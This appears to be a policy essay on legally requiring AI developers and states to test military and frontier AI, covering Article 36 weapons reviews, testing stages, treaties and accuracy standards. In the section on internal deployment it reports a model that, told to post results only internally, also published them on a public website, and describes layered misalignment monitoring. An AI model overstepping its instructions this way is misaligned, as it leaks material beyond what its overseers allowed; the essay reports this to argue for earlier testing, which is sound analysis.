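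Companies have some commercial reasons to take care even without a legal duty. Sari and Evans note that a law-abiding government will not buy a system it cannot use lawfully. Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to armed forces, accepts a responsibility to ensure that its products are "informed" by its customers' obligations under the law of armed conflict, but this is a weaker promise than ensuring that customers can comply.

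Other incentives discourage caution. Venture capital funds want companies to build and sell quickly. Most British AI companies are small, and many have no lawyer on staff, let alone a specialist in the law of war. These companies are unlikely to test for legal problems that no customer has yet asked about.

Competition has a similar effect on developers of general-purpose models. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes how Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. The company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before its models reached a specified level of capability, explaining that such promises do not work unless competitors make equivalent ones. A law that bound every developer would answer that objection, at least within one country.

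International bodies cannot currently fill this gap. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and inspectors who understand nerve agents, but Sofi points out that the organisation cannot make a private company submit its model evaluations. Sofi would require developers to disclose their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. Sofi notes that existing EU and American laws do not specifically address these evaluations.

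The Dutch peace organisation PAX similarly assigns primary responsibility for rules to states in *When algorithms go to war* (2026), but holds that companies, investors and financial institutions also have a key role.

### The danger of relying on industry

Bruun and Goussac agree that legal thinking should begin at the design stage, but they worry that governments will then trust suppliers to deliver systems that are "lawful by design" and stop checking for themselves.

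Bruun and Goussac doubt that companies have the expertise in humanitarian law. They found few references to it on the websites and recruitment pages of Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Shield AI, Anthropic, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin, though Palantir's statement about its customers' obligations is an exception. Websites are weak evidence of what a company's staff know. Bruun and Goussac concede that companies might hire specialists if states demanded it, although many start-ups could not afford them.

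The main difficulty is that nobody can build compliance into a product once and for all, and better lawyers would not change that. The machine-gun vehicle discussed earlier could be lawful at a front line in good weather and unlawful in a crowded town. Its manufacturer controls the sensors and the software, but a commander decides where to send it. Bruun and Goussac therefore want states to remain able to independently verify suppliers' claims about a system.

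This is a good argument against making companies certify that their products are lawful. A busy ministry would be tempted to skip its own review if it had a certificate, and the company would be deciding what the state's obligations mean. Sari and Evans make a related objection to existing British guidance, which tells developers to get their own legal advice on the framework that applies to their products. They argue that companies should take advice about their own obligations, but that only the government can decide what the law of armed conflict requires of Britain.

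The argument is much weaker against a duty to test and report. Measuring how often a program mistakes civilians for fighters takes engineers and good data, which the company is usually best placed to supply.

### Dividing the work between company and state

Under a shared duty, the company would test the system and disclose the results, and the state would verify them and decide how the system could be used. For the target-nominating program, the start-up would report error rates for civilians and fighters, the conditions of each test, the sources of the training data, and the cut-off score and its reasons for choosing it. It would report again when an update changed the results. The ministry would repeat some of the tests on data the company had never seen. Its lawyers would then decide which uses were lawful and on what conditions.

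States would have to write down their requirements before companies could test against them. Goussac and Boulanin want states to turn their general principles into acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation requirements and testing protocols. Britain has not yet done this for the law of armed conflict. According to Sari and Evans, the legal team that reviews British weapons works with existing defence suppliers but has no mandate to deal with industry more generally, including the start-ups that most need guidance. The team is already stretched.

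Verification is also expensive, and a ministry without its own testers would have to rely on what suppliers tell it. Buchan quotes an older warning that sellers "may well make impressive assertions" about a weapon's accuracy or even its legality. Shared facilities could help. In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, built with the company Advai. It evaluates suppliers' models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A start-up that could not afford a large trial might be able to use it, and the ministry would get results it could compare across suppliers.

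Procurement contracts could impose most of this on companies that already have a government customer. Only a statute can impose it on companies that don't yet have such a customer. The statute could require any company developing a product for military use to record its tests from the start and give the record to any state considering buying the product. Sari and Evans allow for such a law when they urge the government to encourage, support "and, where necessary, mandate" industry to design with compliance in mind.

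The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every military product that others might build on it. The developer's record could cover the model's abilities and known weaknesses, and the contractor that adapts the model would add tests of the finished product. Without that record, the contractor would have to guess how the underlying model behaves.

Sharing the work could make it easier for the company and the state to blame each other when something goes wrong, so the law would need to separate their responsibilities clearly. The company would answer for the truth and completeness of its test record. The state would answer for the decision to use the system, even if the company had misled it, though it could then claim damages from the company or prosecute it. The state would keep all its duties under Article 36, and the company would take on a new, narrower duty.

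### Universities

Lawmakers often exempt research, as the EU does for models made solely for scientific purposes, and few university groups could train a frontier model anyway.

By a rough calculation, universities are far from reaching the American and European computing thresholds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. The 16 chips would take about 200 years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and 20 years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵, even if they ran constantly at top speed, which real training does not achieve. A university would need nearly 11,700 chips, at a cost of about $365 million, to reach 10²⁶ in 100 days. Renting them would be cheaper, but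 still far beyond an ordinary research grant.

The same 16 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week, enough to train a small specialised model or adapt a larger published one. Even small models can be dangerous. Some drug-discovery systems, for example, could be used to design poisons. A general exemption for universities would therefore cover some work that should be tested, while a compute threshold already excludes nearly all academic projects.

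Academic work can also end up in weapons without the researchers intending it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in AI. They list more than two dozen military systems, from drone swarms to planning software, and write that many rely on models and tools from civilian research. The researchers often don't know this. Universities can also take part in defence work openly. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has proposed placing military AI research centres in universities, and China's policy of civil-military fusion combines academic and defence institutions.

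Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments will respond to the military value of AI by restricting science, for example by limiting publication and researchers' travel. A university laboratory subject to classification rules may no longer be free to choose its collaborators or publish its results, and students may end up doing secret work they never chose. These harms would come from militarisation rather than testing, but a badly drafted testing law could add to them if it treated every result with a possible military use as sensitive.

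They also warn that universities, companies and individual researchers could become lawful targets if armies use their work. Under Additional Protocol I, a civilian object can lose its protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action. The danger seems real for a data centre that runs an army's targeting software. It is more remote for a scientist, because publishing a paper that an army later uses would not normally count as taking a direct part in the fighting.

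Simmons-Edler and colleagues think no single policy suits every country and sector, and they leave much to each institution. They recommend that universities disclose military funding, keep civilian and military projects apart, and let students and junior researchers opt in to classified work. Universities might also set up boards to review the civil-military implications of AI projects, like the existing boards for biosafety and research on human subjects.

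### What biological research can and cannot teach

Biosafety is an attractive comparison because biologists have accepted outside checks on dangerous experiments for decades without giving up open science. In the United States, the federal select agent regulations require any company or university that holds listed pathogens or toxins to register with the government. Rules on experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, however, have mostly been conditions of federal funding.

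In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order called for a replacement for the oversight policy adopted a year earlier, and for a strategy to govern work done without federal money. That strategy is the part most relevant to AI, because conditions on public grants affect universities much more than private companies, and private companies train the most capable models. An AI law that relied on grant conditions would therefore miss most of the institutions able to build a frontier model.

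Rules based on materials, such as those for pathogens, are a better precedent for who should be bound, but they are hard to apply to AI. An inspector can find a pathogen in a freezer, and a government can list the dangerous ones by name. But anyone who has an AI model can copy the file in minutes, and there is no list of dangerous models until somebody has tested them.

The risks of AI research are also harder to judge in advance. A biologist's proposal names the organism and the planned change, so a committee can often judge the risk before the experiment starts. A computer scientist who proposes to train a model may not know what it will be able to do. A board could still ask sensible questions beforehand about the training data and release plans, but it would need test results to judge the model. Many universities have no one who could seriously test whether a model can help with, say,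 chemical weapons, and it would be unwise for each to set up its own testing.

### Institution or activity

These comparisons favour basing the duty to test on the activity, whoever carries it out. If a university trains a model above the threshold, or builds software that selects targets, the risk to other people is the same as if a company had done it. An exemption based on the type of institution would also be easy to exploit, because a company or ministry could avoid review by moving a risky project to a partner university.

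Different kinds of institution should still meet the duty in different ways. A large company can pay for its own tests, while a university group could send its model to a public testing body, just as a small company might use a government test platform. The university should hold the duty, so that students and junior staff are not personally liable for a missing test. Most academic research would never trigger the duty. For example, a mathematician who proves a theorem about learning algorithms has built nothing to test, even if a company later uses the theorem to train a better model.

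A paper on a more efficient way to train models is one of the hard cases in between. It contains no dangerous system, but it may help its readers build one with less computation. A testing duty would do little here, because a training method has no error rate or dangerous ability of its own. Controlling such research would require a different and far more intrusive kind of rule.

### Two treaties for public and private developers

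Some proposed treaties would apply the same rules to every developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and adds another. The review includes a 2023 draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil that would cap the computation used in training anywhere in the world. It also includes a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify whether states met common standards. Their plan included licences for companies that train large models, but it covered only civilian AI.

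The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would ideally cover models from the public and private sectors, for civilian or military use. It would work as follows:

- A network of national AI safety institutes sets a compute threshold and revises it over time.
- Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies test each model during development, with access to its inner workings.
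- Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
- If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the state must make sure that development pauses.

Research would not be exempt. Even an international laboratory would have to follow the same rules, although several other proposals would allow one to build models forbidden to everyone else. These audits would not replace an Article 36 review, so a military model above the threshold would need both.

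MIRI's draft is much stricter. It rests on the belief that artificial superintelligence, AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, would lead to everyone's death. If Anyone Builds It would have each state ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, for itself and for "any entity within its jurisdiction". The software company's model from the earlier example is 200 times over that limit. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it in advance, through the state, to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The report would include the training code, and the agency would have supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead. Smaller runs would need no approval, so a university could still use its 16 chips for about a week at a time on one model.

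The draft also covers research that involves no training run. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft restricts work on better methods for creating frontier models, training spread across many sites or run on consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. The agency would classify this research as "controlled" or "banned". States would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the agency. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it.

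For universities this would be a drastic change. A state would breach the treaty if it failed to stop a professor from explaining a banned training method in a lecture. MIRI's commentary draws on early American nuclear law, under which some information was "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone thought of it. The courts never settled whether that doctrine is compatible with the constitutional protection of free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. MIRI describes its treaty text as illustrative and its numbers as guesses.

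Both treaties would formally bind only states, but each state would have to control everyone within its borders, so the treaties would cover companies and universities without making them parties. The duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law has the same structure but lacks specific rules about development. A government could adopt this broad coverage for a testing duty without accepting MIRI's ban on training or its limits on research. The two proposals would cover the same people and organizations, and differ mainly over how much risk the world should accept.

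Military laboratories would probably be the hardest to include. A government can send inspectors into a company or a university, but either treaty would also require it to open some of its own secret work to outsiders. Scholefield and colleagues write that their treaty would be effective only if the United States and China joined. In 1977 the leading military powers rejected even an advisory committee on conventional weapons, and an audit of unreleased military models would be far more intrusive.

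## At which stages of research and development testing should happen

Article 36 requires a state to assess whether a weapon would be lawful at each of four stages, when the state studies, develops, acquires, and brings the weapon into service. A law on AI testing could similarly require tests at several stages of a model's life. The stages would not match exactly, because an AI developer is usually the first user of its own model, and because the model keeps changing after customers have it.

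### The stages compared

The table follows the software company's general-purpose model from the first research idea to uses that the company never planned.

| Stage of the model | Nearest stage in Article 36 | What the developer or user can test | What nobody can know yet | What stopping would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research idea | Study | Whether the aim is lawful; small experiments | What a full-size model could do | Some researchers' time |
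| Training plan | Study, then development | Data, computing budget, security | Which abilities will appear | Planning work and booked computing time |
| Training run | Development | Abilities and behaviour of saved copies | The effect of the training still to come | Computation already spent; idle chips |
| Internal deployment | Adoption, by the developer | The model's conduct in real work by staff | How strangers will use it | The model's help with the company's own research |
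| Release | Acquisition and adoption, by customers | Whether safeguards withstand deliberate attacks | Rare failures among millions of uses | Delayed revenue |
| Update | A new review, if the change is large enough | Differences from the last tested version | Side effects in untested conditions | Known faults remain for longer |
| New use | Acquisition or adoption, by the new user | Performance in the new setting | How that setting will change | The new user's project |

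At the start of development, stopping costs little, but nobody knows much about the model. By release, the developer knows far more but has already spent most of the money.

Each stage also suits different kinds of test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers ways to find out whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A developer can run a fixed test on a partly trained model, but can monitor real use only once people are working with the model.

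Under Article 36, a state that develops a weapon for its own army must review it before soldiers use it, even if the state will never sell it abroad. A company that uses a new model to work on its own software is in much the same position, because internal deployment corresponds to adoption. An AI law that applied only from release would leave out a stage that Article 36 covers.

### Why the first review is light

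Buchan notes that a review at the study stage can be less thorough than later ones. Development usually calls for a more intensive review. If the weapon passes review during development or at purchase, the final review before it enters service can be shorter.

The main reason to start with a light review is the lack of evidence. A reviewer with only a proposal can compare its purpose with existing bans and reject a blinding laser, for example, but cannot estimate how often a program will mistake civilians for fighters before anyone has written it. Many studies also lead to nothing, so fully reviewing each one would waste the time of reviewers, who are already in short supply.

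The shorter final review is harder to justify for AI, because retraining a system or using it in unfamiliar surroundings can make earlier test results out of date. The final review can safely be short only if the version and conditions are the same ones the engineers tested.

Distrust of sellers is one reason for the rule that a buyer must repeat the seller's review. Buchan adds that the buyer may combine the weapon with equipment or methods the seller never considered. Britain conducts its own review even when another state's forces already use the equipment. In their Lieber Institute article, Vestner and Borgesano place this review at the stage when the buyer is examining the offer, before it commits to buying.

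A seller's review of an AI system may be honest and competent but still not apply where the buyer will use it. Suppose one army tests a program that nominates targets in cities where nearly every adult has a phone. A second army buys it for a rural region where whole families share a phone. The program may attribute a fighter's calls to his sister. The buyer can reuse the seller's test record to save time, but it has to run new tests on data from the region where it will fight.

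### Why reviews come late, and an attempt to start at design

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) observes that Article 36 reviews typically happen too late in the acquisition process for lawyers, engineers and users to improve the design together. This is partly because the office that wants a weapon usually decides when to submit it, and has little reason to invite objections early. Much of the evidence reviewers ask for, such as accuracy figures, also does not exist until there is a prototype. Private development, discussed earlier, delays the review further.

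Athena AI, a small Australian company, tried to start earlier. In 2018 it began a project with Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre, to build software that recognises people and objects that soldiers may not attack. The software looks for civilians, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury, and warns the operator when it finds them.

The team began with scenarios by a former military legal officer about difficult decisions that soldiers had to make on limited intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and human factors specialists then worked with the engineers on how to express the law in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. The team also keeps a list of ethical risks, with a person responsible for each, and goes through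 it at every milestone.

Lawyers who join this early can influence what the engineers build. Nobody had tested the machine-gun vehicle discussed earlier on surrendering or wounded soldiers. A lawyer who had seen the plan could have asked for pictures of such soldiers while the engineers were still collecting data. Meeting the same request after the vehicle is finished requires new data, retraining and new tests.

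The Australian evidence is encouraging but limited. Bornstein works for Athena AI, and the article is a short reflection written by people close to the project while testing was still under way. They do not compare the software with a similar product that lawyers saw only at the end. Athena AI was also a relatively easy case, because its whole purpose was to protect people. A company building a strike drone might be less willing to involve lawyers during development.

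Roberson and colleagues do not expect other companies to follow this example without mandates for ethical design and assurance, for instance in procurement and testing. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, similarly want the Australian military to include legal and ethical checks when it acquires AI. They would have the military define its requirements, consult the defence industry, and give suppliers a practical method for reducing the risks.

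### Updates and the test of material change

Lawyers disagree about how much review a system needs once it is in service. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. Buchan argues that a material change makes an existing weapon new, and that AI systems therefore do not need continuous review. Australia plans to review an autonomous weapon throughout its life, "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use", according to its defence department's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes. Britain's wording is also stricter than Buchan's, since Britain promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

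The two approaches give similar answers for a security patch. Suppose the ministry's target-nominating program has a flaw that would let an intruder alter the list of targets, and the supplier fixes it without changing the part that scores people. Under Buchan's test, the patch needs no new legal review, much like his example of a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel. A reviewer following the Australian approach might record the patch and ask for evidence that the program still gives the same results. Neither reviewer should delay the patch for long, because the flaw remains until it is installed.

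They also agree that turning a defensive cyber tool into an offensive one is a material change, so the state must review the tool again before using it. In Buchan's example, somebody modifies software that passively protects a state's own networks so that it pursues intruders into theirs. The new review must address questions that did not arise before, such as whether striking back might disable a hospital's computers that an intruder had used for the attack.

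Retraining on new data is the difficult case because it can lower a program's average error while raising its error for some people. Suppose the program wrongly nominates 4 per cent of civilians in the north of a country and 1 per cent in the south. The supplier retrains it on recent data, mostly from the north, and the rates change to 1 per cent in the north and 3 per cent in the south. If the program screens equal numbers of civilians in both regions, its average error falls from 2.5 to 2 per cent, but it now wrongly nominates 300 of every 10,000 civilians in the south instead of 100.

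The program's purpose has not changed, and the supplier meant only to make it more accurate. The change is arguably still material under Buchan's test because it affects where the ministry can lawfully use the program, but nobody would know this without separate tests for each region.

Buchan's test makes good use of scarce lawyers, but it depends on somebody noticing that a change is material. Buchan also warns that systems that learn in service may begin to break the law, and in that case nobody has decided to change anything. It is sensible to run technical tests after every update and at regular intervals, and to involve lawyers when a result crosses a threshold they set beforehand. Similar ideas appear in a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, which lists 16 elements for reviewers of military AI to consider, including whether anyone can monitor the system continuously and whether its users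 can set thresholds for switching it off or reviewing it again.

The tests should compare each update with the last version the lawyers reviewed. If ten updates each raise the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, no single increase looks important, but together they raise a 1 per cent error rate to 3 per cent.

A system may need a new review even if its software and behaviour have not changed. Buchan holds that a state must repeat the review if its legal obligations change, for example when it joins a treaty on autonomous weapons.

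Experience with cyber weapons supports frequent but brief reviews. Vestner and Borgesano explain that armed forces usually tailor a cyber tool to one operation or target and often have to modify it, so they may need to repeat the review even during hostilities. They suggest borrowing a standard from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. That standard requires a new review after significant changes, but not after minor ones that leave the tool's operational effects unchanged. Vestner and Borgesano admit that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. They note that cyber reviews tend to be less formal, and that advice from a commander's military lawyer may be enough.

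This would work for small updates to the ministry's program, since the lawyer knows who uses it and for what. It is a weaker precedent for the company's general-purpose model, because no lawyer can study the circumstances of thousands of different users.

### Testing before internal deployment

Many rules for frontier models take effect at or shortly before release. The access periods in Trump's order and the blocked Senate bill, for example, are counted back from the release date. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months.

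An unreleased model can affect people outside the company developing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on the company's messaging system, but the model also posted them on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and later used it in their own work. The harm was slight, but it might have been greater if the model had posted a stolen password or a working cyberattack.

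During limited internal use, the same model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and improved the model's training and monitoring. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. This episode supports testing before internal deployment but also shows that such tests are not enough, since the failures appeared only when staff gave the model real work.

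A testing duty that began at release would not cover models kept for internal use, and some of the most capable models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

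OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how widespread their fears are. But Anthropic concedes the main point, that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it.

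Companies have started to monitor their models at these earlier stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system, from probes that examine a model's internal activity to AI reviewers and human responders, meant to let people step in before an incident gets worse. OpenAI also monitors behaviour during training. Such monitoring complements prior testing but cannot replace it, because it detects bad behaviour only once that behaviour has begun.

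Testing before internal deployment can delay research. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A short test followed by limited access would delay such work much less than a rule that kept staff away from new models for months.

### Checks on the training run

For the most dangerous abilities, testing may need to start even before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" capability level sufficiently before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting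 development among the features that developers' policies share.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in 2026 on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and did smaller training runs in the meantime. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said its concern about cyber risk came from a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and from early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might reach the Critical level for cyber capability.

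The pause shows that a developer can interrupt training without abandoning a model and use the time for smaller experiments, but it does not show what the interruption cost or whether a company under more financial pressure would have done the same.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities add complexity.

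### A schedule for one model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests and closely monitors them. At external deployment, it adds protection against misuse. A legal testing schedule could use the same stages and add checks before and after them.

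The example below applies such a schedule to the software company's model, using invented dates and results. Training takes 100 days at a steady pace and uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the run passes the European threshold of 10²⁵ on day 5 and the American threshold of 10²⁶ on day 50. Reinforcement learning begins on day 80.

| Gate | What the company checks | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research idea | A one-page note on aims and data | Nothing unlawful or unusually dangerous | Proceed |
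| Training plan | Security, planned tests, and results that would require a pause | Thieves could copy the model too easily | Spend three weeks on security, then start |
| Days 5 and 50 | Short tests on saved copies while training continues | Good programming, but no working cyberattacks | Continue |
| Day 80 | Safety documentation and isolation of the training environment | Adequate | Begin reinforcement learning, with monitoring |
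| Day 90 | The short tests again | Working attacks on a practice network | Pause for two weeks to strengthen containment, then resume |
| Before internal deployment | Two weeks of full tests, with outside evaluators | The model can break into a simulated power grid | Give 50 employees access for four weeks, with no connection to outside networks |
| Before release | Two weeks of attacks on the safeguards | The safeguards hold against the testers | Release on the company's own servers, without publishing the weights |
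| Update | Comparison with the last fully tested version | The model can now work unattended for days | Hold another internal trial first |
| New military use | The record of earlier tests | A contractor wants to build targeting software | Pass the record to the ministry for its own legal review |

The company can decide for itself whether a model passes the first gates, provided it keeps a record. From internal deployment onwards, an outside body should be able to object. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. That may be reasonable for a voluntary policy, but a legal duty would add little if the people who want to use the model could always overrule those who tested it.

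The release decision keeps the model on the company's servers because some faults will appear only after release, and the company can act on them only while it still controls the model. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, accepts that laboratory testing misses some failures that emerge only in the full range of real use, and proposes using AI models to find them from the way users respond.

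### The objection that gates slow research

Even if every test had gone well, this schedule would have delayed release by eight weeks: two for the tests before internal deployment, four for the trial and two for the final tests. The security work and the pause add another five weeks. This delay is a serious disadvantage for a company whose rivals release new models every few months, although a careful developer would do some of the testing anyway. It would hurt small companies more. Roberson and colleagues acknowledge that responsible innovation can take industry a lot of time and money.

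Testing need not slow research much, because the early checks can be brief. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas in a year, of which 20 lead to a training plan and five to a large training run. If it spends half a day checking each idea, three days on each plan and 60 days on each large run, the total is 410 working days. Spending 60 days on every idea would take 6,000. Tests on saved copies of a model also cause no delay unless they find a problem, since training can continue while they run.

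A light gate can easily become a form that everybody signs without reading. Its main value is that, while stopping would still cost little, the company must write down which results would make it stop. By the end of a training run, the company has spent most of its budget and may have promised customers a release date. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An executive can still ignore a limit the company set months before, but has to do so openly if the law requires the company to report it.

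Passing an early review should never count as approval of the finished model. A reviewer who approves a training plan has seen the data and the security arrangements but knows almost nothing about what the model will be able to do.

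## What legal and safety standards a system should have to meet

Every checkpoint in a testing schedule needs a pass-fail standard. For weapons, that standard is existing international law. No comparable body of law sets how dangerous a general-purpose model is allowed to be, and proposals range from letting developers choose their own limits to requiring the government to prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent.

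### The law that counts in a weapons review

Article 36 refers to the Protocol and to "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state. Buchan reads this literally to mean that the reviewer must apply treaties, customary law and general principles of law, and consider human rights and environmental law as well as humanitarian law. Two states that review the same program may then have to meet different standards if they have joined different treaties.

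Buchan illustrates the role of human rights law with an AI system that watches a crowded city in wartime to find threats. Humanitarian law permits and even requires an army to gather intelligence, because soldiers need it to verify targets, but the right to privacy may limit how they do it. The reviewer has to work out whether that right protects people outside the state's territory, whether it protects enemy fighters, and when the state may restrict it during hostilities. If the state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, the reviewer must also consider the eight criteria for mass surveillance that the European Court of Human Rights set out in 2021. These cover matters such as who authorises the surveillance, how long the state keeps the data and which independent body supervises it, so even a perfectly accurate system could fail any of them.

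According to the 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, states agree that reviewers must apply humanitarian law, but some, apparently including the United Kingdom, were still considering whether and how far to apply human rights law. Humanitarian law permits much more death and destruction than human rights law does. Suppose the ministry's target-nominating program finds a fighter asleep at home. The army may attack him during hostilities, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions, but in a police operation officers would normally have to try to arrest him. A reviewer who applied only humanitarian law could approve the program for operations in which the state had no right to kill him.

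Buchan's reading fits the text better, because "any other rule" allows no exception. States can reasonably dispute whether a particular human rights rule binds them in a foreign war. But once they accept that it does, they have no good argument for leaving it out of the review.

States also disagree about parts of humanitarian law. The United States, for example, holds that the Protocol's rule on when civilians lose their protection does not fully match customary law. An American and a British reviewer might therefore disagree about which people the program may nominate.

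### What the review leaves out

Buchan excludes four kinds of assessment from the Article 36 review: a technical review of how efficient the weapon is, an ethical review, a policy review of when to use it, and an economic review of its costs and benefits. The ethical review would include the principles on responsible military AI that many governments have endorsed.

Legal review is separate from assessments of price and military value largely because Article 36 requires states to determine only whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use. The separation also protects the legal finding. If one committee weighed all three together, it might approve a slightly unlawful weapon because it was very useful, which the law does not allow.

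Test results still belong in the legal review when they are evidence on a legal question. A missile that lands 200 metres from its target half the time is merely inefficient if the army fires it only at ships on the open sea, but the same inaccuracy may make it indiscriminate in a town. Ethical concerns can belong in the review for the same reason. If officers tend to approve whatever the program suggests, that is an ethical worry about human judgement and also evidence about whether anyone is verifying the targets.

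### The Martens clause

The line between law and ethics is least clear in the Martens clause, the provision on humanity and public conscience. The ICRC treats the clause as a separate test, while Buchan treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules.

Judges Shahabuddeen and Weeramantry took a position similar to the ICRC's in their dissents from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The view is appealing for AI because Article 36 reviews exist to deal with inventions that treaty drafters did not foresee, such as a weapon that kills without a human decision.

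Britain told the court in 1995 that the clause did not by itself make nuclear weapons illegal, and that this would require a customary rule against them. The United States told a Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons in 2015 that the clause is "not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a middle course in its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000. It held that humanity and public conscience are not independent sources of law, but that judges should refer to them when a rule of humanitarian law is imprecise.

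Buchan has the stronger case on present law. Two dissenting opinions are weak support for a free-standing prohibition when major military powers reject it and an international tribunal has ruled against it. The clause is also hard to apply as a test, because a reviewer might look for the public conscience in opinion polls, votes at the United Nations or the statements of humanitarian organisations, and these may conflict.

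The narrower reading can still affect a decision. The Protocol requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and nobody has settled what this means for a machine. A reviewer guided by the clause could read that requirement strictly and conclude that someone must check the video before the vehicle fires whenever a soldier is able to. That would rule out autonomous fire in many places, but not at a front line where the radio link is down and nobody can check. Governments that want to forbid it there too would do better to agree on a treaty, as the ICRC urges, than to rely on a clause whose meaning has been disputed for decades.

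### Why an accuracy score does not show that a system is lawful

The rule of distinction sets no permitted error rate, and a commenter on the ICRC blog post saw this as a central difficulty for reviewers. If an AI system recommends targets, the state must decide how certain a recommendation has to be before an operator acts on it, and whether the system must match or outperform a human who does everything feasible to tell civilians from combatants.

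A human benchmark is attractive because it doesn't demand perfection, but it needs careful definition. A rested analyst with an hour of video makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier with two seconds to decide, and a supplier could choose whichever comparison favors its product. The fair comparison is with the people who would otherwise make the same decision, given the same information and time. Even then, a system as accurate as a human analyst could do more harm, because it can nominate thousands of people as targets each day.

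The more basic problem is that accuracy alone does not reveal how many of the people a system flags are combatants. Suppose 1 person in 50 in a district is a combatant, and the ministry's program classifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians correctly. Among 10,000 residents there are 200 combatants and 9,800 civilians:

- It correctly flags 95 per cent of the 200 combatants, or 190 people.
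- It wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 civilians, or 490 people.
- It flags 680 people in all, of whom 190, or about 28 per cent, are combatants.

A program that is "95 per cent accurate" can be wrong about nearly three out of four people it nominates when few of the people it screens are combatants. In a camp where half the people are combatants, the same program, with the same accuracy score, would be right about 95 per cent of its nominations.

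Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt must also be presumed a civilian. The ICRC post warns reviewers about "normative inversion", in which a system in effect treats everyone as a target until shown otherwise. An officer who attacked people only because the program had flagged them would come close to this, since most of those flagged would be civilians.

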